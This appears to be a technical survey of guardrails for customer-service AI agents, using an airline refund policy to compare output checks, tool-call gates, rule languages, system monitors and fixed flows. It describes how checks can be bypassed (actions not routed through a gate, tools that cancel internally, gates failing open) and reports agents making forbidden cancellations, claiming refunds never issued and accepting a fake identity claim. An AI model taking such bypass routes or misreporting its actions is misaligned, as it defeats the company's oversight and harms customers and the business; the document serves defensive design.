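| One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 622 (55%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked if the source supports the whole reply | 274 | 991 (88%) |

AWS advertises up to 99% accuracy, both in the title of its launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), which specifies accuracy "at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' paper, the number above 99% is soundness, which they define as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. The system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%, but a check that approved nothing would score 100%. Its accuracy in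 the usual sense, the share of right verdicts, was 42.4%. About 1 in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong. The advertised figures may rest on other tests, but in this one the system recognised only 15% of correct answers.

An and colleagues accept this trade-off because a wrong approval in a regulated business can do real harm, while an unapproved answer can go to an employee or back to the model. For the airline, a valid verdict is good evidence that a reply is correct, but the lack of one is little evidence that it is wrong. If the airline sent only replies judged valid, it would hold back most of its correct ones.

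### Where the translation fails

The solver's reasoning is exact, so the weak points are the translations of the policy and the reply. An and colleagues examined both in a case study of Ryanair's refund policy. Ryanair rules out refunds early in the document for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions further down, such as being denied boarding. The language model turned both passages into rules without linking them, so the system returned "impossible" when a draft reply correctly stated that a passenger who had been denied boarding could get a refund.

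In other places, the policy itself was unclear. For example, it offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours but leaves open whether passengers who flew anyway qualify, so a person had to decide. After several person-hours of corrections, the system approved 45.5% of the correct answers, up from 25%, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. There were only 62 test cases, and about two-thirds were not held out during the corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

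An and colleagues list tables of numbers, cross-references, unstated assumptions and unclear pronouns as further difficulties. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes looking for mistranslations by translating the logic back into plain language, translating that into logic again and having a solver compare the two logical versions. Agreement is evidence of a faithful translation, though a model that makes the same mistake twice would pass.

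A faithful translation can also leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In its example, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might count as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. The service also checks only complete replies in US English, and it reports results without blocking anything, so the company has to write the code that acts on them.

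### Supervisor models at Sierra and Decagon

Sierra and Decagon, which sell customer-service agents, have published accounts of their output checks. Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* describes "supervisors", models that run in parallel with the agent and review each reply as it is generated. They verify facts, enforce policy and monitor tone, and they can redirect the conversation or pass it to a person. Decagon's *Designing layered guardrails for reliable AI agents* (Bae, 2025) describes a supervisor model that reviews every reply before it is sent. It checks whether the reply stays on topic, fits the conversation and agrees with the known facts. If it finds an unsupported statement, it can revise the reply or start a handover.

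These are company accounts, and neither includes a miss rate or a false-block rate. They show that vendors consider model-based checks fast enough for live conversations, but an airline would have to test the supervisors on its own policy to find out how many errors they catch.

Replicant's *Balancing the tradeoffs of supervisor LLMs in real-time conversations*, another vendor's account, recommends several supervisors with narrow tasks because they respond faster than one supervisor that has to rule out every error. But each extra supervisor also wrongly blocks some responses.

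### What to do with a failed reply

When a reply fails a check, the harness can have the agent rewrite it, replace it with a fixed text, ask the customer a question, or hand the conversation to a person.

A rewrite keeps the conversation going but requires another draft and another check. If drafting takes two seconds and checking one, a reply that passes on the second attempt arrives after six seconds instead of three. In an example from Strands Agents, an agent emails account summaries to bank customers. Its first draft contains the full account number and exact balance. A check finds them and returns an instruction to show only the last four digits and round the amounts, and the second draft passes.

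Rewriting an answer works best when the check shows what is wrong with it. An and colleagues fed their solver's findings back to a model that answered questions about six companies' policies. After three rounds, the share of answers rated valid rose from 9% to 46%, though the same system produced both the feedback and the ratings. Each validation takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so three rounds can add about 45 seconds.

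Replacing a blocked reply with fixed text, such as "I can't confirm that, but here are our refund rules", needs no further generation and adds almost no delay. But if the check was wrong, the customer gets no answer to a valid question. Asking the customer for more information adds a turn to the conversation and works well when a fact is missing, for instance when an insured passenger hasn't given her reason for cancelling.

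A handover is the most inconvenient option for the customer, because they have to wait minutes for a free employee, or until the office opens. Bae says Decagon's agent passes on a summary, which saves the customer from explaining everything again but doesn't shorten the wait.

### Speech that has already begun

All these responses work only if the customer hasn't yet received the draft. By default, NeMo Guardrails holds back the entire reply until the checks have finished. Because this makes long replies feel slow, NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes a mode that checks the text in chunks of about 128 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) as the model produces it. Larger chunks give the check more context, while smaller ones reduce the delay. One setting sends the text to the customer before checking it, so a forbidden sentence may already be on her screen when the block arrives.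 NVIDIA leaves the company's own software to handle that case.

How much a check can stop on a phone call depends on the agent's architecture. In a chained design, one component turns speech into text, a language model writes the reply, and another component reads it out. OpenAI recommends this design to developers who want to inspect the text between the stages. When a single model takes in audio and produces audio directly, nobody can check a reply before the agent starts speaking, as the vendor Quiq points out, so checks can only run during the speech. OpenAI's toolkit for such agents lets developers set how much text accumulates between checks (100 characters by default), and a failed check can interrupt the reply.

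Interrupting the model doesn't immediately stop the speech, because the model generates audio faster than the customer hears it. Pydantic, which makes software for building agents, notes that the application must also clear the audio waiting to be played. "Your refund is approved" takes about two seconds to say. If the customer hears it before the application clears the audio, the agent has to retract the statement, and she may well hold the airline to it.

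### How false blocks add up

False blocks build up over a conversation just as false alarms do. If a check wrongly blocks a share f of permitted replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n turns is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a check wrongly blocks a permitted reply on 1% of turns, about 18% of 20-turn conversations will contain at least one false block (1 − 0.99^20). At 2%, the rate at which Rebedea and colleagues' moderation rails blocked helpful requests, the figure would be about 33%. To keep it to 5% or less, an airline's check could wrongly block at most about 1 permitted reply in 390. Adding checks has the same effect as adding turns. With four checks that each err independently on 1% of turns, 55% of 20-turn conversations would contain a false block.

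Errors often cluster. A classifier that misreads one customer's way of writing will probably misread her next message too, so false blocks affect fewer people, but affect each of them more often. With 20 turns per conversation and a 1% chance of a false block on each turn, the average is still one false block per five conversations, but fewer than 18% of conversations contain one.

The effect of a false block depends on what the system does next. A rewrite makes the customer wait a few seconds longer. If the system instead hands each blocked conversation to an employee, and the errors are independent, an airline with 10,000 such conversations a day would hand over about 1,800 of them unnecessarily. This favours trying a rewrite first and handing over only if the new draft also fails.

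### When the action and the reply disagree

Suppose the agent cancels the three-day-old ticket and then drafts "Your booking is cancelled and the refund is on its way." The output check correctly blocks this, and the agent rewrites it as "I'm sorry, this ticket doesn't qualify for a refund." The new draft agrees with the policy and passes, but it doesn't tell the customer that the booking has already been cancelled.

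A reply can also pass the policy check when it reports an action the agent never took. The passenger who booked last night is entitled to her money, so "I've refunded your ticket" is consistent with every rule in the policy, even if the agent never called the refund tool. Code can catch this by comparing the action in the reply with the harness's log of tool calls, and can then have the agent issue the refund or correct the message. An unauthorised cancellation is harder to repair, because the seat may already be sold to someone else. To prevent it, a check has to run before the cancellation tool does.

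## How an action is checked before it runs

A gate examines each tool call before the harness runs it. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, current data) → allow or reject

The gate reads data but changes nothing, and it doesn't use a language model, so the same tool call on the same data always gets the same answer. If the gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result. The agent can then try another action or explain the refusal to the customer. Reddy and colleagues run several gates in a fixed order, and the first rejection stops the call.

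### Two calls through a cancellation gate

The airline's cancellation rule takes a few lines. This version also rejects a cancellation if the passenger has already flown part of the trip, a condition that Reddy and colleagues include in their cancellation gate.

```
cancellation_gate(tool, args, data):
  if tool is not cancel_reservation: allow
  r = data.reservations[args.reservation_id]

  1. if r has a flown segment:                  reject
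  2. if r is at most 24 hours old:              allow
  3. if the airline cancelled the flight:       allow
  4. if r.cabin is business:                    allow
  5. if r.insurance covers data.stated_reason:  allow
  6. otherwise:                                 reject
```

Suppose the agent calls `cancel_reservation` for the customer who bought a basic economy ticket three days ago. She hasn't flown, so line 1 doesn't apply. The booking is 72 hours old, the flight is going ahead, the cabin isn't business and she has no insurance, so the gate reaches line 6 and rejects the call. For the passenger who did book last night, the gate stops at line 2 and allows the call.

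The first customer also claimed to have booked last night, but her claim has no effect because line 2 uses the purchase time in the booking record. Without gates, Reddy and colleagues' agents almost always failed the task with the false context, but with gates they succeeded in all 16 runs.

Line 5 is weaker because the gate can't verify the customer's stated reason for cancelling. Reddy and colleagues limit the method to rules that code can decide from the call and the current data, which excludes rules that need legal interpretation or human judgement.

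### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, response

Developers can write gates as ordinary functions, as Reddy and colleagues did in Python. A separate rule language lets other employees, such as compliance staff, read and change the rules without editing the agent's code.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. In their example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The airline's rule could look like this:

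```
rule @cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check   !is_eligible_for_cancellation
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A developer still has to write `is_eligible_for_cancellation` as code, and that function would contain the six lines above.

AgentSpec can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a predefined action, or having the model reconsider. A customer-service company has to be careful about asking the user, because the user is the customer. A rule can require her to confirm a change to her booking, but a request for an exception to the refund policy has to go to an employee for approval.

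If no rule applies to an action, AgentSpec lets it run. For example, if an airline adds a voucher tool and forgets to write a rule for it, its agent can issue any voucher.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on coding agents, household robots and self-driving cars, and its checks took only milliseconds. The rules for coding agents flagged 333 programs, but the researchers inspected them and judged 58 harmless. In the robot tests, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

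### Progent: allow and forbid

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite default and blocks any call that no rule allows. A new voucher tool would be unusable until someone wrote a rule allowing it. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, and the software applies the forbid rules before the allow rules. When Progent blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user, or send the agent a message explaining the problem.

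These conditions can test only the call's arguments. A call to `cancel_reservation` contains a booking number, so no condition on it can test whether the booking is less than 24 hours old. To handle such facts, Progent has a model rewrite the rules as the agent learns more. For example, after the agent has read an eligible booking, the model could propose a rule that allows cancellation for that booking number only.

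A solver compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. If P is the current set, P′ the proposed one and A(P) all the calls that P allows, the new rules take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The model can narrow the agent's permissions by itself, but widening them requires approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6% of the updates needed approval.

Progent is designed mainly to protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents, and it treats the user's own request as legitimate. But an airline customer may ask for something the airline doesn't allow, and a model that derives permissions from "please cancel my ticket" would probably allow the cancellation. Progent's "generic policies" suit an airline better because a person writes them, they apply to every task, and an action they forbid stays forbidden even if the model's rules permit it.

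### Cedar: rules at a gateway

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for writing access rules. Each rule permits or forbids requests based on who is asking, the action and the resource, with optional conditions. The example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a user named John to process refunds below $500. Cedar denies a request unless at least one rule permits it, and a matching forbid rule overrides every permit.

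AWS uses Cedar in a product for agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each request an agent sends to its tools and checks it against the rules. Employees can write a rule in plain language, which the service converts to Cedar. This conversion can go wrong in the same way as translating a refund policy into logic, so someone has to check the result.

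The conditions can use the call's arguments and the user's login token. They can enforce the $500 limit if the tool pays out exactly the amount in the call, but they can't enforce a limit per customer, because the rule checks each request separately. Two $400 refunds to the same customer would both pass. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar is stateless by design, which makes it a poor fit for rules about the order of actions or earlier parts of a conversation.

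The cancellation rule depends on the booking's age, which is in neither the arguments nor the token. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors, custom functions that the gateway runs before or after a tool call. The company could write an interceptor that looks up the booking and applies the rule.

Cedar's simplicity makes its rules easier to analyse. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains how a solver can search for a request that one set of rules allows and another rejects. If the solver proves that no such request exists, an employee who has tidied up the rules can be sure they still allow and reject the same requests.

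| | AgentSpec | Progent | Cedar in AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a rule | Trigger, condition, response | Allow or forbid, tool, conditions, response | Permit or forbid, user, action, resource, conditions |
| What conditions can read | The user's request and the run so far, through custom code | The call's arguments | The call's arguments and the login token |
| If no rule matches | The action runs | The call fails | The call fails |

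### Failing open and failing closed

Gates can crash. Suppose some bookings made through a partner website record the purchase time without a time zone, which causes an error in line 2 of the cancellation gate. If the gate fails open, the cancellation goes ahead. If it fails closed, the harness rejects the call or sends the customer to an employee.

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open. When a gate hits an error, the harness records it and runs the original call, so that a bug in the gate doesn't block valid requests. At an airline, this choice would make every ticket from that partner website refundable until someone noticed the errors in the log. A gate that failed closed would block valid requests, and customers' complaints would probably reveal the bug sooner.

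The wording of a rule can also determine what happens when it fails. *How We Built Cedar* explains that Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error. If the airline writes "permit cancellation when the booking is eligible" and that rule produces an error, nothing permits the cancellation and the gateway blocks it. If the airline instead permits all cancellations and adds a rule that forbids ineligible ones, an error in the second rule lets an ineligible cancellation run. The two versions are equivalent when there are no errors, but the first is safer.

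A company can make this choice separately for each tool. Ariel Assaraf, head of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a similar approach in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. Approved read-only queries run automatically, reversible changes get tighter checks, and irreversible ones need a person's approval. He says requiring approval for every action in a live system made agents nearly useless during incidents. Under this approach, the airline would let the agent read bookings even when a check breaks, but would block cancellations and refunds.

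### The airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. They ran each task five times with gates and five times without, using gpt-4o-mini as the agent and gpt-4.1 as the simulated customer. In the runs without gates, 78% of failures were silent.

The main set contained four gates. One blocked ineligible cancellations, one checked changes to baggage, and one blocked changes to the number of passengers, which the policy never allows. The fourth blocked changes to any record that the agent hadn't read during the session.

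With these gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, or from 74 to 105 of 250 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was wide, from 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. However, a repeat of the comparison with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same result, an increase from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with pass^5 rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

If the gates caused this improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they blocked something. At least one gate fired in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

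Because gpt-4o-mini is old, these figures show how gates can help but not how often today's agents break rules. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They ran each task only five times and didn't repeat this comparison, and the confidence interval for the gain was 0.4 to 20.8 points.

The gates fired in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that the newer model still attempts forbidden changes. But not all of the gates were accurate, so in some of those runs they may have blocked changes that were allowed. In three tasks where gates fired, GPT-5.2 did worse with them than without them.

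### A precise gate and an imprecise one

The researchers checked every blocked call against the task's reference solution. A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that were correct. The table includes a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which they tested but left out of the main set.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly | Wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
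| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was as deterministic as the other gates, so it repeated the same mistake. A company that counted every blocked call as a prevented violation would have considered this gate a success.

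When Reddy and colleagues removed one gate at a time from the set of five, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. Removing any of the others raised it, even the passenger gate, which had never blocked a call wrongly. Some of these differences may be due to chance. A gate can also block a forbidden change without helping the agent finish the task. The airline would still want the passenger gate, because it prevents changes the policy forbids.

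The measured benefit also depends on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks where this type of failure was common, the gain in the same runs was 30 points instead of 12.4. The researchers wrote their gates for this airline policy and tested them on the same set of tasks throughout, so precision on new requests could be lower.

### Tools that enforce their own rules

Gates helped the airline agent because the airline's tools allow actions that break its policy. The retail tools in τ²-bench already check many of the shop's rules. On eight retail tasks, adding a gate reduced successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference within the range of chance. Much of the decline came from a bug that made the gate reject corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

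Reddy and colleagues conclude that a company should skip gates that repeat a tool's own checks, or build the rule into the tool. For the airline, a check inside the booking system would also apply to employees and to other software that cancels tickets. A separate gate makes more sense if the booking system belongs to a supplier and the airline can't change it.

### A proven rule with unproven facts

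A company that uses a check like the baggage gate needs a way to know that its code matches its policy. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification. The system works in six steps.

1. A person describes the rule in plain language and provides a description of the agent and its data.
2. A language model writes a Python function that applies the rule. It also writes pre-conditions, which must hold before the function runs, and post-conditions, which must hold afterwards.
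3. The system lists ambiguities and asks the person to resolve them. If nobody is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation.
4. The system generates tests and has the model correct the function until it passes.
5. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.
6. Once the agent is in use, a language model reads the agent's inputs and outputs before each action and extracts the values that the function needs. The function then allows or blocks the action.

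The proof in step 5 establishes a statement of the form

{pre-conditions} function {post-conditions}

which means that if the pre-conditions hold when the function starts, the post-conditions hold when it ends. For the cancellation rule, a post-condition could say that the function returns "allow" only if the passenger hasn't flown and at least one of the four grounds for cancellation applies. The proof would cover every combination of values, including those that nobody tested.

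The proof wouldn't cover step 6. Suppose a customer who booked three days ago writes "I booked last night," and the model enters 11 as the number of hours since booking. The function returns "allow," as proved, because that is the right answer for an 11-hour-old booking, and the airline refunds a three-day-old ticket. To prevent this, code should fill in every value that exists in a record, and the model should supply only values that the airline has only in the customer's words, such as her reason.

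The conditions can also be wrong, because a language model writes them too. Miculicich and colleagues say the verification is only as sound as a person's check that the conditions match what the company meant.

The system was tested on two sets of access rules. It made no errors on rules about which hospital staff may see which patient data. On rules that bar certain users from certain actions on websites, the version based on GPT-4o caught 99% of the violations, but about 9% of its blocks were wrong. The proof covers only the function, so such errors probably come from the extracted values or the conditions.

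### After a rejection

An agent still has to serve the customer after a guardrail blocks one of its actions. Miculicich and colleagues compared several ways of responding to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks that included malicious instructions.

| Response to a violation | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 38% | 0% |
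| Stop only the offending tool call and return no result | 45% | 0% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 62% | 12% |
| Stop the tool call and name the broken rule | 63% | 0% |

The block kept the agent from taking the forbidden action, and the explanation helped it finish its task. Reddy and colleagues also designed their gates to return a reason, and they acknowledge that some of their gain may come from this message rather than the block.

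The airline's cancellation gate could return "Basic economy, booked 72 hours ago, no insurance: not eligible. Explain the rule to the customer," which would give the agent the facts it needs for its reply. But a reason doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover. In the task where the agent failed all five attempts, Reddy and colleagues' gates gave a reason, and the agent still kept running into the same rejection.

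### Calls that never reach the gate

A check has no effect on an action that doesn't pass through it. Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that pass through a check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool over the network, starting another program, opening its own internet connection, delegating work to a second agent, or submitting a job for later. It then identifies which paths pass through a check in each of eight set-ups, one of which has no check.

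| Where the check is | Paths it always covers, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No check | 0 |
| Gateway for tools reached over the network | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct internet connections blocked | 1 |
| Gateway that also handles local tools, with direct connections blocked | 3 |
| The harness's own permission check | 5 |
| Permission check plus gateway | 5 |
| Rule engine inside the agent's process | 5 |
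| Kernel (the core of the operating system) | 13 |

The table leaves out some other paths that depend on how a company has set up its system. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission check doesn't increase the total, because the permission check already covers the calls that reach the gateway.

Toyoda and colleagues also measured coverage by running 15 actions in each set-up, though these involved only four of the 15 paths. The permission check and gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and opening network connections, ran unchecked. ActPlane, a product that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Its coverage was well below what is possible from the kernel, because a product monitors only the operations its developers chose. Together, the permission check, gateway and ActPlane would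 have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

These figures don't show whether the checks made the right decisions. Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked if it reaches the control, even if the control applies a bad rule.

A typical customer-service agent has fewer ways to act than a coding agent. If it can only call an airline's booking tools and can't run programs, all its actions may pass through a gateway. AWS describes its gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't bypass, but says enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through it.

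Even a simple agent can have a way around the gate. Suppose the airline adds a tool called `rebook_passenger`, which books a new flight and then cancels the old ticket. The gate checks the call to `rebook_passenger`, but the cancellation happens inside the tool, so the rule for `cancel_reservation` never applies. The rule is also bypassed if the agent can add a booking to a list that another program refunds overnight. The airline therefore needs to find every way the agent can cause a refund, not only the tools with "refund" or "cancel" in their names.

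Restricting access to the booking system also helps. If only the gateway has the password, the booking system rejects any call that bypasses the gateway. Assaraf says his company's agents never receive unrestricted credentials.

### What system-level monitors add

Some agents need to run programs, for example to analyse a corporate customer's spreadsheet. A gate that checks only the command "run this script" can't determine which files the script will read or where it will send data. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that first runs the command in isolation and observes its effects.

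1. Tether starts the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so that any changes stay separate from the real files.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, and holds back outgoing network requests.
3. From these records, it works out a list of simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload this file to that address".
4. It checks the actions against the rules. If they pass, it applies the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

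Tether also keeps a sensitivity label for each file. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, which the rules allow. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report, and Tether marks the report as sensitive. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it. A rule based only on the command would treat both uploads the same way.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the rule language in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs. They proved, for instance, that adding a rule that permits an action can never override another rule that denies it. These proofs assume that Tether has identified the actions correctly, so they also tested that step with randomly generated file operations.

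Tether was tested on two collections of coding tasks. Among the runs whose actions it could trace, it stopped every attack and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. Some of these false blocks occur because Tether assumes that confidential data may have moved whenever a program reads a confidential file and later writes another file, even if the two files are unrelated.

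Tether can't follow database queries or background services in detail. It could stop a script from contacting the booking system or uploading passenger records, but because a refund is a change in the airline's database, it couldn't tell whether a ticket is refundable. That depends on the fare class, the purchase time and the insurance, which the cancellation gate reads from the booking record.

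## Moving decisions from the model into fixed flows

A gate checks an action after the model has chosen it. A company can also take that choice away from the model with a fixed flow, a sequence of steps set in code that the model can't reorder or skip. At the airline, code would check the customer's identity and fare, and the model would handle only the conversation around those checks. Salesforce rebuilt its agent product, Agentforce, around this idea and made the new version generally available in February 2026.

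### What the developer writes and what runs

In a guide for software architects, Salesforce describes three stages.

1. A developer writes the agent in a language called Agent Script. Logic instructions, such as conditions, calculations and tool calls, run as code. Prompt instructions are ordinary sentences for the model. People who prefer not to write code can edit the same script on a visual canvas.
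2. A compiler turns the script into an Agent Graph, a machine-readable plan made of tasks and the transitions between them.
3. When a customer writes, a program called the Atlas Reasoning Engine moves through the graph. It calls the model at tasks that contain a prompt instruction and runs the others as code.

The script divides the agent into subagents, each responsible for one job, such as cancellations. A subagent has three blocks. `before_reasoning` runs as code before the model receives any input. The model does its work in `reasoning`, which combines code with prompt instructions. `after_reasoning` runs as code after the model responds, and it can move the conversation to another subagent. The engine goes through the blocks when a conversation enters the subagent, after every tool call, and for every new message.

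The model still makes several decisions. It usually picks the subagent for each message, chooses among the available tools and writes the reply.

### The airline's cancellation as a flow

The airline's script could look like this in simplified notation. Lines that start with a vertical bar are prompt instructions, and `cancellation_rule` is the same test as in the cancellation gate.

```
subagent verify_customer:
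  reasoning:
    | Ask for the booking number and the code we texted.
    tool check_code            (sets verified and booking_id)
  after_reasoning:
    if verified: go to cancel_booking

subagent cancel_booking:
  before_reasoning:
    record   = get_reservation(booking_id)
    eligible = cancellation_rule(record)
  reasoning:
    | If the booking isn't eligible, explain why.
    | If it is, ask the customer to confirm.
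    tool cancel_reservation    (available when eligible)
  after_reasoning:
    if cancelled: go to send_confirmation
```

Suppose the customer with the three-day-old basic economy ticket contacts the airline.

1. She writes "Please cancel my ticket, I booked it last night." A model compares her message with the subagents' descriptions and picks `verify_customer`.
2. The model asks for the booking number and the code. When she sends them, it calls `check_code`, which compares her code with the one the airline sent and sets `verified` to true.
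3. Code moves the conversation to `cancel_booking`.
4. Code reads the booking record. The ticket is 72 hours old and she has no insurance, so `eligible` is false.
5. The engine leaves `cancel_reservation` out of the list of tools it sends to the model, and the model explains the rule.
6. She insists that she booked last night. Her message starts another pass through the blocks, which gives the same result, so the tool stays hidden.

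For the passenger who did book last night, the cancellation tool is available, but the model still decides whether to call it. If the airline wants to be certain that the cancellation follows her confirmation, the developer has to trigger it in code.

Salesforce advises developers never to let the model set the variable that controls a tool. The airline can follow this advice for the fare and the purchase time, but not completely for insured passengers, because their reason for cancelling comes from the conversation.

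The guarantees also depend on details of the platform. `before_reasoning` can run several times within one turn, so code there that issues a $50 goodwill voucher could issue it more than once. A tool stays available after the model uses it unless code closes it again, so the model may keep calling it. If the developer marks a tool's output for display to the customer, the engine can skip `after_reasoning` and any checks in it.

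### Six levels of control

Kharrat and van Leuken put Agent Script at the top of a scale on which each level adds to the one below. The airline examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the company adds | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subagents and tools with descriptions only | The model picks a tool because its description fits the message |
| 2 | Written instructions | "Check the fare before you cancel" |
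| 3 | Company documents and data | The agent looks up the refund policy before it answers |
| 4 | Variables | The software stores the booking number for the whole session |
| 5 | Tools that run fixed code | One tool checks the fare and then cancels |
| 6 | Agent Script | Code verifies the customer before the cancellation tool appears |

At level 5, the steps inside a tool are fixed, but the model decides whether and when to use it. That is enough to prevent a forbidden refund if the tool checks the fare itself. Level 6 matters more for steps that must always happen or must happen in a certain order.

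Kharrat and van Leuken promise "absolute precision" at level 6, but this is a company claim and can apply only to the steps that run as code.

### Why Salesforce changed its design

Early versions of Agentforce relied heavily on prompts like "do X, then Y, then Z", which were hard to trust with authentication and permissions, according to the Salesforce engineer Elijah ben Izzy in *Agentforce's Agent Script*. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Phil Mui describes a test in which an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email" to an early refund agent. The agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared the refund.

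Another reason was that models dropped instructions. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, reportedly said that models start to omit instructions when they receive more than eight, according to Longport, a financial news site relaying a report by The Information. Madhav Thattai, who runs Agentforce, doesn't give a number, but he says in TechTarget's *Salesforce Agentforce head discusses future of AI agents* that models make mistakes more easily as instructions become more complicated.

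Small error rates also add up over a long list of instructions, as they do over many turns. If a model follows each instruction 98% of the time, with independent errors, it follows all 15 instructions on a list in only 74% of conversations. Thattai says some customers need processes to run correctly 99.9% of the time.

The best-known case concerns Vivint, a home security company. Salesforce's *Agentforce Brings Vivint Customer Service Teams 24/7 Support* (2024) confirms that Vivint adopted Agentforce, but the account of the problem comes from the press. According to Longport, Vivint told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction, but the agent sometimes didn't, for unspecified reasons. Vivint and Salesforce then set up "deterministic triggers", so that code sends the survey every time.

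A gate could not have solved Vivint's problem, because an agent that forgets the survey makes no call to block.

Press reports presented the change as a loss of confidence. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". A spokesperson denied that the company was retreating from the models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Thattai told Thomas Morgan that the aim was more control over how agents work, but also that models become less consistent as processes grow more complex. The press and company accounts differ mainly in tone. Salesforce sells tools that provide this control, so it has a commercial interest in saying that models are inconsistent.

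Customers seem to have wanted the change too. LeMagIT's *TDX 2026* (2026) reports that companies using Agentforce were asking for finer control. According to Salesforce executives, just over 4,000 of roughly 23,000 customers had put an agent into production by February.

### Replicant's division of labour

Replicant, which sells voice agents for call centres, uses a similar design. *AI agent guardrails* (Pavez, 2026) gives the company's principle as "Don't let an LLM make a decision that you don't need an LLM for" and describes three uses for code.

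Fixed flows can prevent actions. When a caller wants to cancel an order, code checks whether the order is eligible before starting the cancellation workflow. If it isn't, the workflow doesn't start, and the software sends the model a reminder that the order is ineligible. Salesforce's bank-transfer example instead starts the workflow but hides the critical tool until the checks pass. For the airline's refund rule, both methods have the same effect.

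Code can also trigger required actions. If a company has to tell every caller from New York about a certain health plan, code checks the caller's state as soon as the agent has collected it and, if it is New York, has the agent read a prepared text aloud.

The third use is to keep information from the model. To verify a caller by email address, software compares the address she gives with the one on file. The model never receives the address on file, so it can't reveal it. The airline could treat the code it texts to customers in the same way.

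Pavez says that such measures make violations far less likely, and Mui makes similar claims for Agentforce, but neither reports error rates with and without fixed steps. People outside these companies give similar advice, which shows support for the idea but not how well it works. IT Brew's *How to keep an agent focused (and why that’s important)* describes identifying a caller as a task that may need only ordinary code. It also quotes an analyst who recommends many small agents, each with one tightly limited decision.

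### Soteria: checking a plan before it runs

Researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake evaluated a related method in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026). They have the model write a new flow for each request and check it before the agent acts.

1. Before the agent goes into use, a language model translates the policy into formal rules. People then compare them with the policy clause by clause and correct them. The airline policy became 24 rules. The researchers also prepare reusable plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking.
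2. When a customer makes a request, the model writes a plan that sets out the tool calls, their order and the conditions for each branch.
3. A verifier called Dafny tries to prove that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules. If a proof fails, the model receives the error and can try again, up to eight times.
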